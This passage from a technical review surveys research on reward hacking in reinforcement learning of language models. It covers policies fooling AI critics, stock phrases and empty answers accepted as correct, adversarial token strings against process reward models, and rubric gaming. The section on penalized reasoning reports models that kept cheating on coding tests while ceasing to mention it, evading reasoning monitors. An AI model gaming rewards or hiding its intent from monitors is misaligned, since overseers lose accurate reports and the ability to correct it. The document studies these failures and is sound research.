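where S is the overseer's rating in that game and R is its opponent's. An overseer that is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then measured how each side's rating in a game changes with a model's general ability. In a game of planting and detecting hidden flaws in code, general ability helped the side that planted the flaws more. In a game where a judge hears two opposing debaters, it helped the judge and made no difference to the debaters. The judge's own quality then determines the result, so the alternative to the gap account is a special case of this model. The games involved no training, however, so they don't show how quickly a policy learns to exploit a critic.

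To separate the two accounts, a researcher needs pairs in which the worse critic has the larger lead. Wang defines the lead as

lead = logit(critic's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). To track how far a policy had exploited its critic, Wang used a "fooled fraction",

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

where f is the current false positive rate and f₀ the rate before training. It is 0 at the start and 1 when the critic accepts every wrong answer. Wang chose two comparisons before running most of the experiments.

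| | 0.5B policy, Qwen2.5 3B critic | 1.5B policy, Qwen2.5 7B critic | 0.5B policy, Qwen2.5 1.5B critic | 1.5B policy, Qwen2.5 3B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's lead | 2.40 | 1.49 | 1.76 | 0.99 |
| Critic's AUC | 0.844 | 0.873 | 0.740 | 0.808 |
| Steps until h reached 0.3 | 17 | 45 | 14 | 23 |
| Steps until h reached 0.5 | 26 | 90 | 19 | 37 |
| Average h in steps 101–150 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

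The first two columns are one comparison, and the last two are the other. In both, the policy exploited the critic with the larger lead sooner and more thoroughly, which is the opposite of what the gap account predicts. In the first comparison, h reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner with that critic.

Comparisons of the two policies under the same critic are less consistent. According to the gap account, the larger, stronger policy should exploit a critic sooner. It took longer with the Qwen2.5 3B critic, and with the 7B critic both policies reached an h of 0.3 at about the same time. The larger policy did reach 0.5 much sooner with the 7B critic, but h levelled off just below 0.5, so small fluctuations determine when a run crosses that value.

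Over all 12 pairs, h late in training had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the critic's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with its lead (−0.80 to 0.34). Only the correlation with AUC is clearly different from zero, but the difference between the two correlations could be chance. Neither AUC nor lead is clearly correlated with the speed of exploitation. For any one policy, the lead is the logit of the AUC minus a constant, so both rank the critics identically. With only two policies, the design can't do much to distinguish them.

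A critic's AUC also depends on the policy it judges. Wang measured AUC on each policy's own answers, and all four critics that judged both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. This agrees with the earlier finding by Zhou, Xu and colleagues that stronger models' errors are harder to catch. A policy's strength may therefore still matter, by lowering its critic's AUC.

One added pair matched a Qwen3 0.6B critic with the larger 1.5B policy. The policy exploited this critic no sooner than it had exploited the Qwen2.5 1.5B critic. But the small critic solved 58.5% of the test problems, nearly as many as the policy, so it was hardly weaker. Wang's experiment therefore barely tests the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy is much more capable than its critic. All the policies were tiny, their solutions had at most 256 tokens, and the critics couldn't reason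 before answering. Critics might behave quite differently if they had time to check each step, or if they read traces a hundred times as long.

### Predicting exploitation before training

A critic's size is a poor guide to how well it will hold up in training. Within each family, the larger critic held up better, but among critics with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the smaller policy's late h was 0.37 with Qwen, 0.67 with Llama and 0.85 with OLMo.

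Wang screened eight measurements on the first eight pairs. The best was the calibration slope, which is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with the critic's raw score. Ignoring signs, its rank correlation with late h was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed the prediction formula before training the smaller policy against three new critics.

AUC predicted the correct order of these three critics, and the calibration slope didn't. The slope's average error in predicting h was 0.188, about twice AUC's 0.095. The slope mostly reflects how widely a model's raw scores spread, which varies between families for reasons unrelated to judging. AUC's success is weak evidence, since a random guess would put three critics in the right order one time in six.

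### Collapse onto empty answers

Some policies stop attempting the problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy wrote only a stock phrase of the kind that introduces a solution. The critic, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting these answers even though it had been given the correct one. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the outputs ended up as the same phrase.

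The researchers then sent ten responses without content to a range of critics. On average across five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 67% of the time, GPT-4o 15% and o1 6%. These are older models, but the results show that a critic's accuracy on normal answers is a poor guide to how often it makes such errors. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human judges on normal answers almost as well as GPT-4o did (Cohen's kappa 0.88 and 0.90).

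Larger critics weren't reliably safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 7B and 14B versions judged well and had few false positives, while the 32B and 72B versions accepted far more empty responses. But Wang's larger critics accepted fewer fluent errors than smaller ones from the same family, so a single score can't measure how well a critic avoids both kinds of error.

Hiding the question from Qwen2.5-72B cut its acceptance of empty responses to GSM8K problems from 88% to zero. When the model could see the question, it may have solved the problem itself, found that its result matched the reference answer, and answered "Yes" without checking the response. Hiding the question helped much less on general reasoning problems, where a critic often needs the question. Asking the models to write out their reasoning and taking a majority vote lowered the 72B model's false positive rate but raised the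 7B model's from 13% to 40%.

Training the critic worked better. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 solutions to their first sentence, labelled them wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7B critic fine-tuned on this mixture accepted 0.1% of the empty responses, and its agreement with human judges remained at 0.90.

Whether a policy finds such an exploit depends partly on luck. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs and within about 170 steps. Developers can notice a collapse by reading a few answers or tracking their length. Fluent errors like those in Wang's experiment are harder to spot because the answers still look like solutions, so someone has to check the mathematics.

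### When true quality rises and then falls

The classic study of over-training against an imperfect reward found a more gradual decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and called its scores the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. The gold score first rose and later fell, roughly following

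gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constant α describes the early benefit of training, and β describes the growing harm. The score peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. If α is three times β, the score peaks when d is about 7.4, and the whole gain is gone by the time d reaches about 20.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could train for longer before its quality declined. The policy's size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked after moving almost the same distance, and the difference between their predicted and gold scores was nearly the same. This is evidence against the gap account, though it comes from two policy sizes and from trained reward models rather than prompted critics.

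Kenton and colleagues' run without debate followed this curve, with real learning first and decline later. Wang's experiment showed no clear rise. Even with the true reward, these policies learned little in 150 steps, and the critics accepted many wrong answers from the start.

If quality rises and then falls, developers need to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how far a policy should move. With M human or AI comparisons behind the reward model and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

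√min(ln M, K)

Moving much further than ln M adds no benefit and risks a decline. More data helps very slowly, since doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons, ignoring constants. The rule closely fits experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, but it has no direct counterpart for a prompted critic, which hasn't learned from a set of comparisons that can be counted.

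### Steering away from narrow peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a remedy that lets the policy move as far as it likes. They argue that exploits tend to be narrow peaks, where a small change to the policy's parameters makes the reward drop sharply. An answer that earns its reward through odd formatting loses it when the formatting changes slightly, while a sound solution should survive a change of wording. Their method therefore maximizes

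expected reward − γ × ‖gradient of the expected reward‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Near a narrow peak the gradient is large, so the penalty pushes the policy towards broader ones. The computer estimates the penalty's effect by calculating the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once a small step away. This adds about a tenth of a second to a training step that spends more than seven seconds generating answers.

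The researchers tested the method on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 policies of the same sizes as Wang's. A Qwen2.5 1.5B critic saw the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The table shows the policies' true accuracy.

| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| AI critic, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| AI critic, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| AI critic, gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |
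| Answer-checking program, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |

The larger policy lost nearly all its ability without a penalty, but scored within about five points of a policy trained with an answer-checking program when the gradient penalty was added. The gradient also grew when exploitation began, and developers can observe this increase without knowing the right answers.

The theory behind the method assumes that the true reward changes smoothly between similar answers, but in mathematics changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a critic's scores may have broad peaks in the wrong place, and the penalty could then lead the policy towards them. Fluent errors like those Wang found may be an example, since a critic that overlooks a wrong sum will probably still overlook it after the policy rewords the solution. The exploits in this experiment involved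 strange formatting, and the critic had the answer key, so the results don't show whether the penalty would help against plausible mistakes that a critic must find without one.

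## Rewarding the reasoning steps instead of the answer

The judges in the previous experiments gave each solution a single reward. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, so training could reinforce the sound steps in a failed attempt and discourage the mistakes in a successful one. This should help most on long traces, where a single reward carries the least information about any one step.

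### Which step earned the reward

When only the final answer is rewarded, GRPO learns which steps help by averaging outcomes over many answers. Suppose one opening step leads to the right answer 50% of the time and another 40%. Everything later in the trace also affects the outcome, so it takes about 200 answers with each opening before the difference reaches twice its standard error. A long trace contains many such choices. A critic that identified the better opening could reward it the first time it appeared.

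Groups in which every answer gets the same reward teach the policy nothing, and they are common on hard problems. If the policy is right with probability p, the chance of such a group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

where G is the number of answers in the group. With p at 5% and groups of eight, this happens in about two groups out of three. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, counted the problems on which every answer by a small Qwen model failed. These made up 46% of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 83% of a harder collection. One pass of GRPO over the data lowered the shares only to 40% and 78%.

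### Correct steps and promising steps

People can provide the PRM labels that record whether a step is valid. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI had annotators label individual steps of model-written solutions to create the PRM800K dataset.

Human marks are expensive, so later projects such as *Math-Shepherd* (2024) estimate the labels automatically. A model takes a solution up to a given step and finishes it several times, and a program compares the results with the answer key. The label is

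completions that reach the right answer / completions tried

This number measures how often the model reaches the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. If a step contains an error that the model usually corrects later, six of eight completions may still reach the right answer, so the wrong step scores 0.75. A valid step towards a dead end may score 0.125. On a yes-or-no question, even a nonsensical step scores about 0.5, because a guess is right about half the time.

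The label also depends on the model that finishes the solution, because a stronger model can reach the correct answer after more of the bad steps. Eight completions are also a small sample. When the true success rate is 50%, the estimate is off by at least 25 percentage points 29% of the time.

### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs

DeepSeek's researchers listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts in their description of R1. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and they couldn't collect human labels at the necessary scale. They worried about reward hacking with PRMs too, and retraining a PRM to keep up with the policy would have required more resources and complicated training. They still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, where no policy learns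 from the scores.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), known as PRIME, also reports a need for retraining. Gupta and Joshi cite its finding that a PRM left unchanged after its initial training loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds, much as preference models did in early RLAIF. PRIME therefore keeps updating the PRM on the policy's latest answers, using only the correctness of the final result. This avoids new step labels, but developers need an answer key throughout training.

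### Training against a PRM alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the score from a process reward model (PRM) is the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, once with each of two openly available PRMs.

| | Skywork PRM (1.5B) | Qwen PRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| What a step's score estimates | chance of eventual success | whether the step is correct |
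| Reward for a whole answer | score of the last step | lowest score of any step |
| Reward during training | from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | 1.0 within 100 steps |
| Best accuracy or final result | 3–4% at best | fell to 0% |
| What the policy learned to write | elaborate, flawed solutions | one stock sentence |

With the Qwen PRM, the policy ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so a critic that only checks for errors has nothing to penalize. Using the lowest step score as the reward especially favors such answers, because they make no mathematical claims that could fail. If each step of a real solution has an independent 95% chance of passing, a nine-step solution has only a 63% chance of passing.

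The Skywork PRM estimates progress, so it gives less reward to an empty introduction. The policy trained with it wrote long solutions that looked like competent mathematics. To test whether the reasoning had improved but still fallen just short of the right answers, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics, then scored them again.

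| Solutions scored by the Skywork PRM | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The researchers attribute this share to style and the other 57% to content. But that 57% may not reflect better mathematics, since accuracy hardly rose. Rewording individual sentences can leave other superficial features in place, such as the layout and the number of steps.

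The 43% is also uncertain because the researchers did not report rewording the untrained policy's solutions, so some of the drop may come from the rewording itself. That effect is probably small, because in a separate test on ordinary solutions, rewording lowered a larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02 on average.

The low accuracy is weaker evidence against the PRMs than it seems. At 3–4% accuracy, the policy solved about one of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, so it would probably have learned little even from a perfect critic, and the experiment has no run with the true reward for comparison. The rise in reward is stronger evidence, because the PRMs gave high scores to answers that were almost all wrong.

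### What the two PRMs notice

Before the training runs, Tiwari and colleagues altered existing solutions or the accompanying questions and recorded how the scores from two 7-billion-parameter PRMs changed. The scores range from 0 to 1.

| Alteration | Change in Qwen PRM's score | Change in Skywork PRM's score |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
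| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

They conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing instead of verifying reasoning. That is too strong for the Qwen PRM, whose score fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the question changed, even though the solution was just as fluent. This PRM does compare the solution with the question in some respects, though its score hardly changed when the question was missing.

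The averages also conflict with the paper's description of the swapped questions. The paper says the Skywork PRM reliably penalizes them, typically by about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly fails to. But the averages show a small drop for Skywork and a larger one for Qwen, so it is unclear which PRM is better at this check.

In another test, the researchers used the PRMs' gradients to search for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight solutions that the search had not used, 100 such tokens raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork PRM's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen PRM's fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

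The Qwen PRM resisted this attack completely, yet a policy reached its maximum reward within 100 training steps. The attack could only add text, which can't raise the lowest step score unless it changes how the PRM scores the faulty step. A policy can also leave out the faulty step, along with the rest of the solution.

### Consulting the PRM only when every answer fails

Agrawal and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on PRM scores, but they used MATH problems, many of which the policy could solve. They used the same Qwen PRM as Tiwari and colleagues, and included a control run rewarded by an answer-checking program. The table shows the policy's accuracy after training with different rewards on three sets of problems, including AMC, another American school competition.

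| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| PRM, step scores multiplied into one reward | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| PRM, separate reward for each step | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| Answer checker, with the multiplied PRM score as a fallback | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| Answer checker, with PRM step rewards as a fallback (VeriGate) | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

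The 71.1% and 31.2% results come from two separately trained policies, not from different points in one run. Giving each step its own reward and using the PRM only as a fallback each avoided most of the damage on GSM8K, but only the fallback helped on AMC.

VeriGate uses the PRM's reward only when all eight answers in a group are wrong. If some are right and others wrong, the policy learns from the answer checker alone, as in ordinary GRPO. If all are right, it learns nothing. The PRM therefore never ranks a wrong answer above a right one. If the policy learns a trick on hard problems and carries it over to easier ones, the answer checker will penalize the trick there whenever it makes answers worse.

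When the PRM is in use, each step receives its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the same answer:

c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S

where r_j is the PRM's score for step j and S is the number of steps. The step's advantage is

A_j = (c_j − mean of all c in the group) / standard deviation of all c in the group

The sum credits a step for what it makes possible later. Agrawal and colleagues argue that summing smooths out errors in individual scores. Without the sum, VeriGate's accuracy fell to 38.4% on MATH-500 and 21.7% on AMC.

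They also prove that shifting or multiplying every c in a group by the same positive amount doesn't change the advantages, so a policy gains nothing from a trick that raises every c equally. Ordinary GRPO already cancels such changes in the rewards for whole answers, so this property can't explain why the fallback works better.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, summing them also encourages writing more steps. Suppose a group contains just two wrong answers, one with two good steps scored 0.9 each and the other with four mediocre steps scored 0.5 each.

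| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good steps: sum c | 1.8 | 0.9 | – | – |
| Good steps: advantage | 0.98 | −0.73 | – | – |
| Mediocre steps: sum c | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mediocre steps: advantage | 1.36 | 0.41 | −0.54 | −1.49 |

The mediocre answer's first step gets the strongest encouragement because more steps follow it. The last step of each answer gets a negative advantage, even where the PRM scored it 0.9. Using the PRM only on groups where every answer failed limits the harm but doesn't remove the incentive.

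### How much the fallback adds

*VeriGate* reports an average improvement of about 20% over ordinary GRPO for the small policy. This is the average of the relative gains on six sets of problems, and most of it comes from AMC. The small policy's average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8%. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, it rose from 42.0% to 43.6%, partly because the policy solved one more AIME problem. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

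The larger policy did almost as well with the PRM as its only reward, scoring 92.0% on GSM8K compared with 92.3% with the answer checker. This doesn't show that larger policies are safer to train this way, because Agrawal and colleagues also used a different training method for each policy. They trained the larger one with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, but they trained all of the small policy's weights.

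The PRM was most useful on problems where the answer checker gave almost no useful signal. The researchers collected 2,969 MATH problems that the small policy still failed every time after a first round of training, and trained policies on these alone. The policy trained with the answer checker then scored 20.0% on MATH-500, compared with 36.4% for the one trained on multiplied PRM scores and 35.0% for VeriGate. The PRM may not have taught the policy anything new, and may only have prevented some of the harm from training on such hard problems with almost no correct answers.

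The PRM is also least reliable on the problems where VeriGate uses it. Its scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500, but on harder problem sets it gave many correct solutions low scores. An improved PRM would help most on problems that are hard even for the people who label its training data.

Policies exploited the same Qwen PRM in very different ways in the two papers. Tiwari and colleagues' policy shrank its answers to one sentence, while the wrong answers that earned high scores in *VeriGate* were longer and had more steps than those that earned low scores. Multiplying step scores below 1 should penalize extra steps, so the PRM must have scored many steps in these long answers close to 1. A developer who watched only for short answers would have missed the exploit in *VeriGate*.

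Scores from a second PRM gave some sign that the policy was exploiting the first. When Agrawal and colleagues trained on the hard problems with multiplied scores, the policy's answers averaged 0.51 on the Qwen PRM but 0.03 on Math-Shepherd's PRM. Answers from the policy trained with VeriGate averaged 0.20 on the Qwen PRM and 0.14 on Math-Shepherd's. The researchers take this as evidence that VeriGate led to better reasoning, but both policies got fewer than 2% of the problems right. Math-Shepherd's PRM also makes errors, and it measures how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is valid.

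### Steps that a proof checker can score

Some of these problems disappear when a program can check each step. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, a proof consists of commands called tactics, and a computer verifies each one. Kim and Yun (2026) used Lean's error messages to assign step rewards in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. If a proof fails, the tactics before the first error get one fixed score and everything from the error onwards gets another. The policy receives these rewards in addition to the ordinary reward for a complete proof.

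After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model STP-Lean proved 59.2% of the theorems in the MiniF2F benchmark within 64 attempts each, up from 56.7%. Its score on the harder ProofNet benchmark stayed at 19%. Kim and Yun report that adding step rewards worked better than the complete-proof reward alone in most settings. The gains were modest even though the step labels contained no false positives in the formal sense.

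Lean's labels have the opposite weakness to estimates of promise, because Lean accepts any valid tactic, even one that brings the proof no closer to completion. A policy could in principle collect rewards for valid but useless tactics, much as the policy trained on the Qwen PRM did for an empty sentence. The reward for completing the proof counteracts this.

Kim and Yun also disagree with *VeriGate* about adding up later rewards. They tried a version of this and found that it made training unstable. They argue that it makes little sense for proofs, because a later success can't compensate for an invalid step. In informal mathematics, however, a model can notice a mistake and return to an earlier point, so later steps contain more information about whether an attempt was worthwhile.

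### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

Scoring a policy's reasoning can also make that reasoning a less accurate record of what the policy is doing. Developers read reasoning traces partly to catch cheating, such as a coding model's plan to make tests pass without solving the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally extended to the written reasoning.

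Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

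The other figures suggest that the model openly admitted only about a tenth fewer shortcuts by the end, although the 61% could imply a much larger drop. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it mentioned about 89 and kept silent about 11. With 26% more shortcuts at the end, it would have mentioned about 80 of 126 and kept silent about 46, roughly four times as many as before. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the cheating was getting worse.

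In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less and less in the other run, though one pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

OpenAI researchers had tested such a penalty deliberately in 2025. They had GPT-4o read a stronger model's reasoning on programming tasks, and lowered the stronger model's reward when the reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With light training, the model became more capable and cheated less, so the penalty looked like a success. With more training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing down its intention.

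These experiments penalized cheating rather than mathematical mistakes, so they don't show that a PRM would make a policy conceal its errors. But a PRM creates a similar incentive. If expressing doubt or trying a bad approach lowers the score, the policy can raise its score by leaving them out, even if it reasons no better.

Omissions are less of a problem in a final written solution. A proof must be complete as written, so a good critic can penalize a policy for leaving out a necessary step. The proof doesn't need to record how the policy found it, so developers can have a critic grade every step of the finished proof without showing the critic the private reasoning.

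This separation is imperfect because GRPO also applies the advantage to the private reasoning, so reasoning that comes before successful solutions becomes more likely, whatever it contains. But the reward doesn't depend directly on how the reasoning reads, and in Google's comparison run this was enough to keep mentions of shortcuts roughly constant.

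## AI judges for open-ended answers in medicine, science and writing

A rubric makes the judge of medical advice answer many narrow questions instead of one vague question about quality. But the list of criteria can also be wrong, so a policy can exploit errors in the rubric as well as errors by the judge.

### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is usually the total weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose a user has twisted an ankle and asks what to do.

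| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the signs that call for an X-ray | 5 | met | not met |
| Advises resting and raising the ankle | 3 | not met | met |
| Uses plain language | 2 | met | met |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Answer B mentions that some ankle injuries need an X-ray but doesn't specify which. If the judge wrongly counts this as meeting the first criterion, B's reward rises to 1.0, above A's. In a GRPO group of just these two answers, A's advantage changes from +1 to −1, so one false positive makes training lower the probability of the better answer.

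Rubric judging takes a lot of computation because a judge must check every answer against every criterion. With 16 answers per question and 26 criteria, that means 416 verdicts each time the question comes up. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation by using a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the judge. When the model wrote out its verdicts on science answers, it scored 0.443 against GPT-4o's verdicts (macro-F1, the average of its F1 on met and unmet criteria). A simple classifier that read the same model's internal activations scored 0.835, another sign that models can hold information about errors that they don't express.

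Training a policy with the classifier's rewards raised its rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Using an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts instead raised the score to 0.594 and took more than ten times as much judging time. However, a policy can raise its rubric score without giving better answers.

### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the rise in a model's rubric score is real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with rewards from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the same answers against the same rubrics, so any disagreement with the training judge was about the verdicts and not the choice of criteria.

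| | Weak judge, medicine | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medicine | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Verdicts that wrongly credited a criterion | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Verdicts that wrongly rejected a criterion | 6.8% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Newly credited criteria that were wrong, during training | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

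The second and third rows show shares of all verdicts, not false positive and false negative rates. In medicine, the panel accepted only about a quarter of the criteria for the untrained policy's answers, so wrong credits were a much larger share of credits than of all verdicts. They made up roughly 36% of the weak judge's credits and 18% of the strong judge's.

For the last row, the researchers compared the policy's answers every 25 training steps and looked at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous comparison. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

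The share of new credits that are wrong could rise from 39% to 65% even if the policy weren't exploiting the judge. If a policy gains 60 real credits and 40 false ones in one interval, 40% of the new credits are wrong. If it later gains only 20 real credits and the judge still makes 40 random errors, the share is 67%. But random errors would appear and disappear without raising the total reward. Under the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off, which suggests that the policy was learning to produce false positives.

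Results were similar on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained on the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained on the strong judge reached 31.6%. The policy therefore learned something useful from the weak judge before exploitation began to lower its score. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in wrong credits, although Mahmoud and colleagues did only one training run per setting.

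They also sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as a recommendation without the required explanation of a second option. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic, as in the ankle example. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The researchers conclude that the errors reflect a general difficulty in applying rubrics. However, language models did the sorting, which may have made the two judges look more alike.

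The panel makes mistakes too. Its members had a macro-F1 of 79–81% against about 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each field. The strong training judge did about as well, at 80%, so some of the credits counted as its errors may have been correct. The weak judge scored 76% in medicine and 75% in science. However, the answers in this test came from older GPT-4 models, and a judge may do worse on answers from a policy that has been learning what the judge accepts.

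Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues tested a cheaper measure. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. The measure tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91–0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. It could help a developer decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal a bad rubric, because it only measures progress toward that rubric's criteria.

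### Good judging of a bad rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. Judging the criteria more accurately can't resolve this disagreement, because the judges were the same and only the standard changed.

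The judges without the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long. The rubrics encouraged this, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding faults or required the judge to check that the content was true. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

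Answers that met more of the "include this" criteria contained more incorrect claims, largely because they were longer and made more claims overall. The proportion of claims that were incorrect hardly changed. A patient may still be harmed by acting on one false statement in a long answer.

The 78.4% partly reflects the judges' instructions. They had no question-specific rubric, but their prompt told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The prompt's description of a bad answer closely matches the trained policy's weakness. The panel's preference for the untrained model was also much weaker on HealthBench questions. Excluding ties, a majority of the judges preferred it in 57% of comparisons there, compared with 82% on the original questions.

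Using a stronger training judge reduced the drop in overall quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The weak judge's errors added to the rubric's, so a developer who saw only the final policy could not have told how much each contributed.

### When easy points make up for a missed emergency

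*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding the points from all criteria into one total is also a problem, because an answer can miss the most important piece of advice and make up the lost points by meeting several easy criteria.

The paper describes training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scoring it in two ways on HealthBench. The coverage score, which developers usually report, used criteria written for each case. The appropriateness score used criteria agreed on by physicians, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

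The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the roughly one-point change from rewording an answer without changing its meaning.

Their remedy is to put related criteria into groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a group contains three criteria of equal weight. Under the ordinary sum, meeting two earns two-thirds of the points, but under the group rule it earns nothing. The expected benefit of learning to meet one more criterion is

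group's share of the total weight × probability of meeting all the others in the group

if the criteria are independent. A policy therefore gains little from an easy point in a group it will probably fail anyway.

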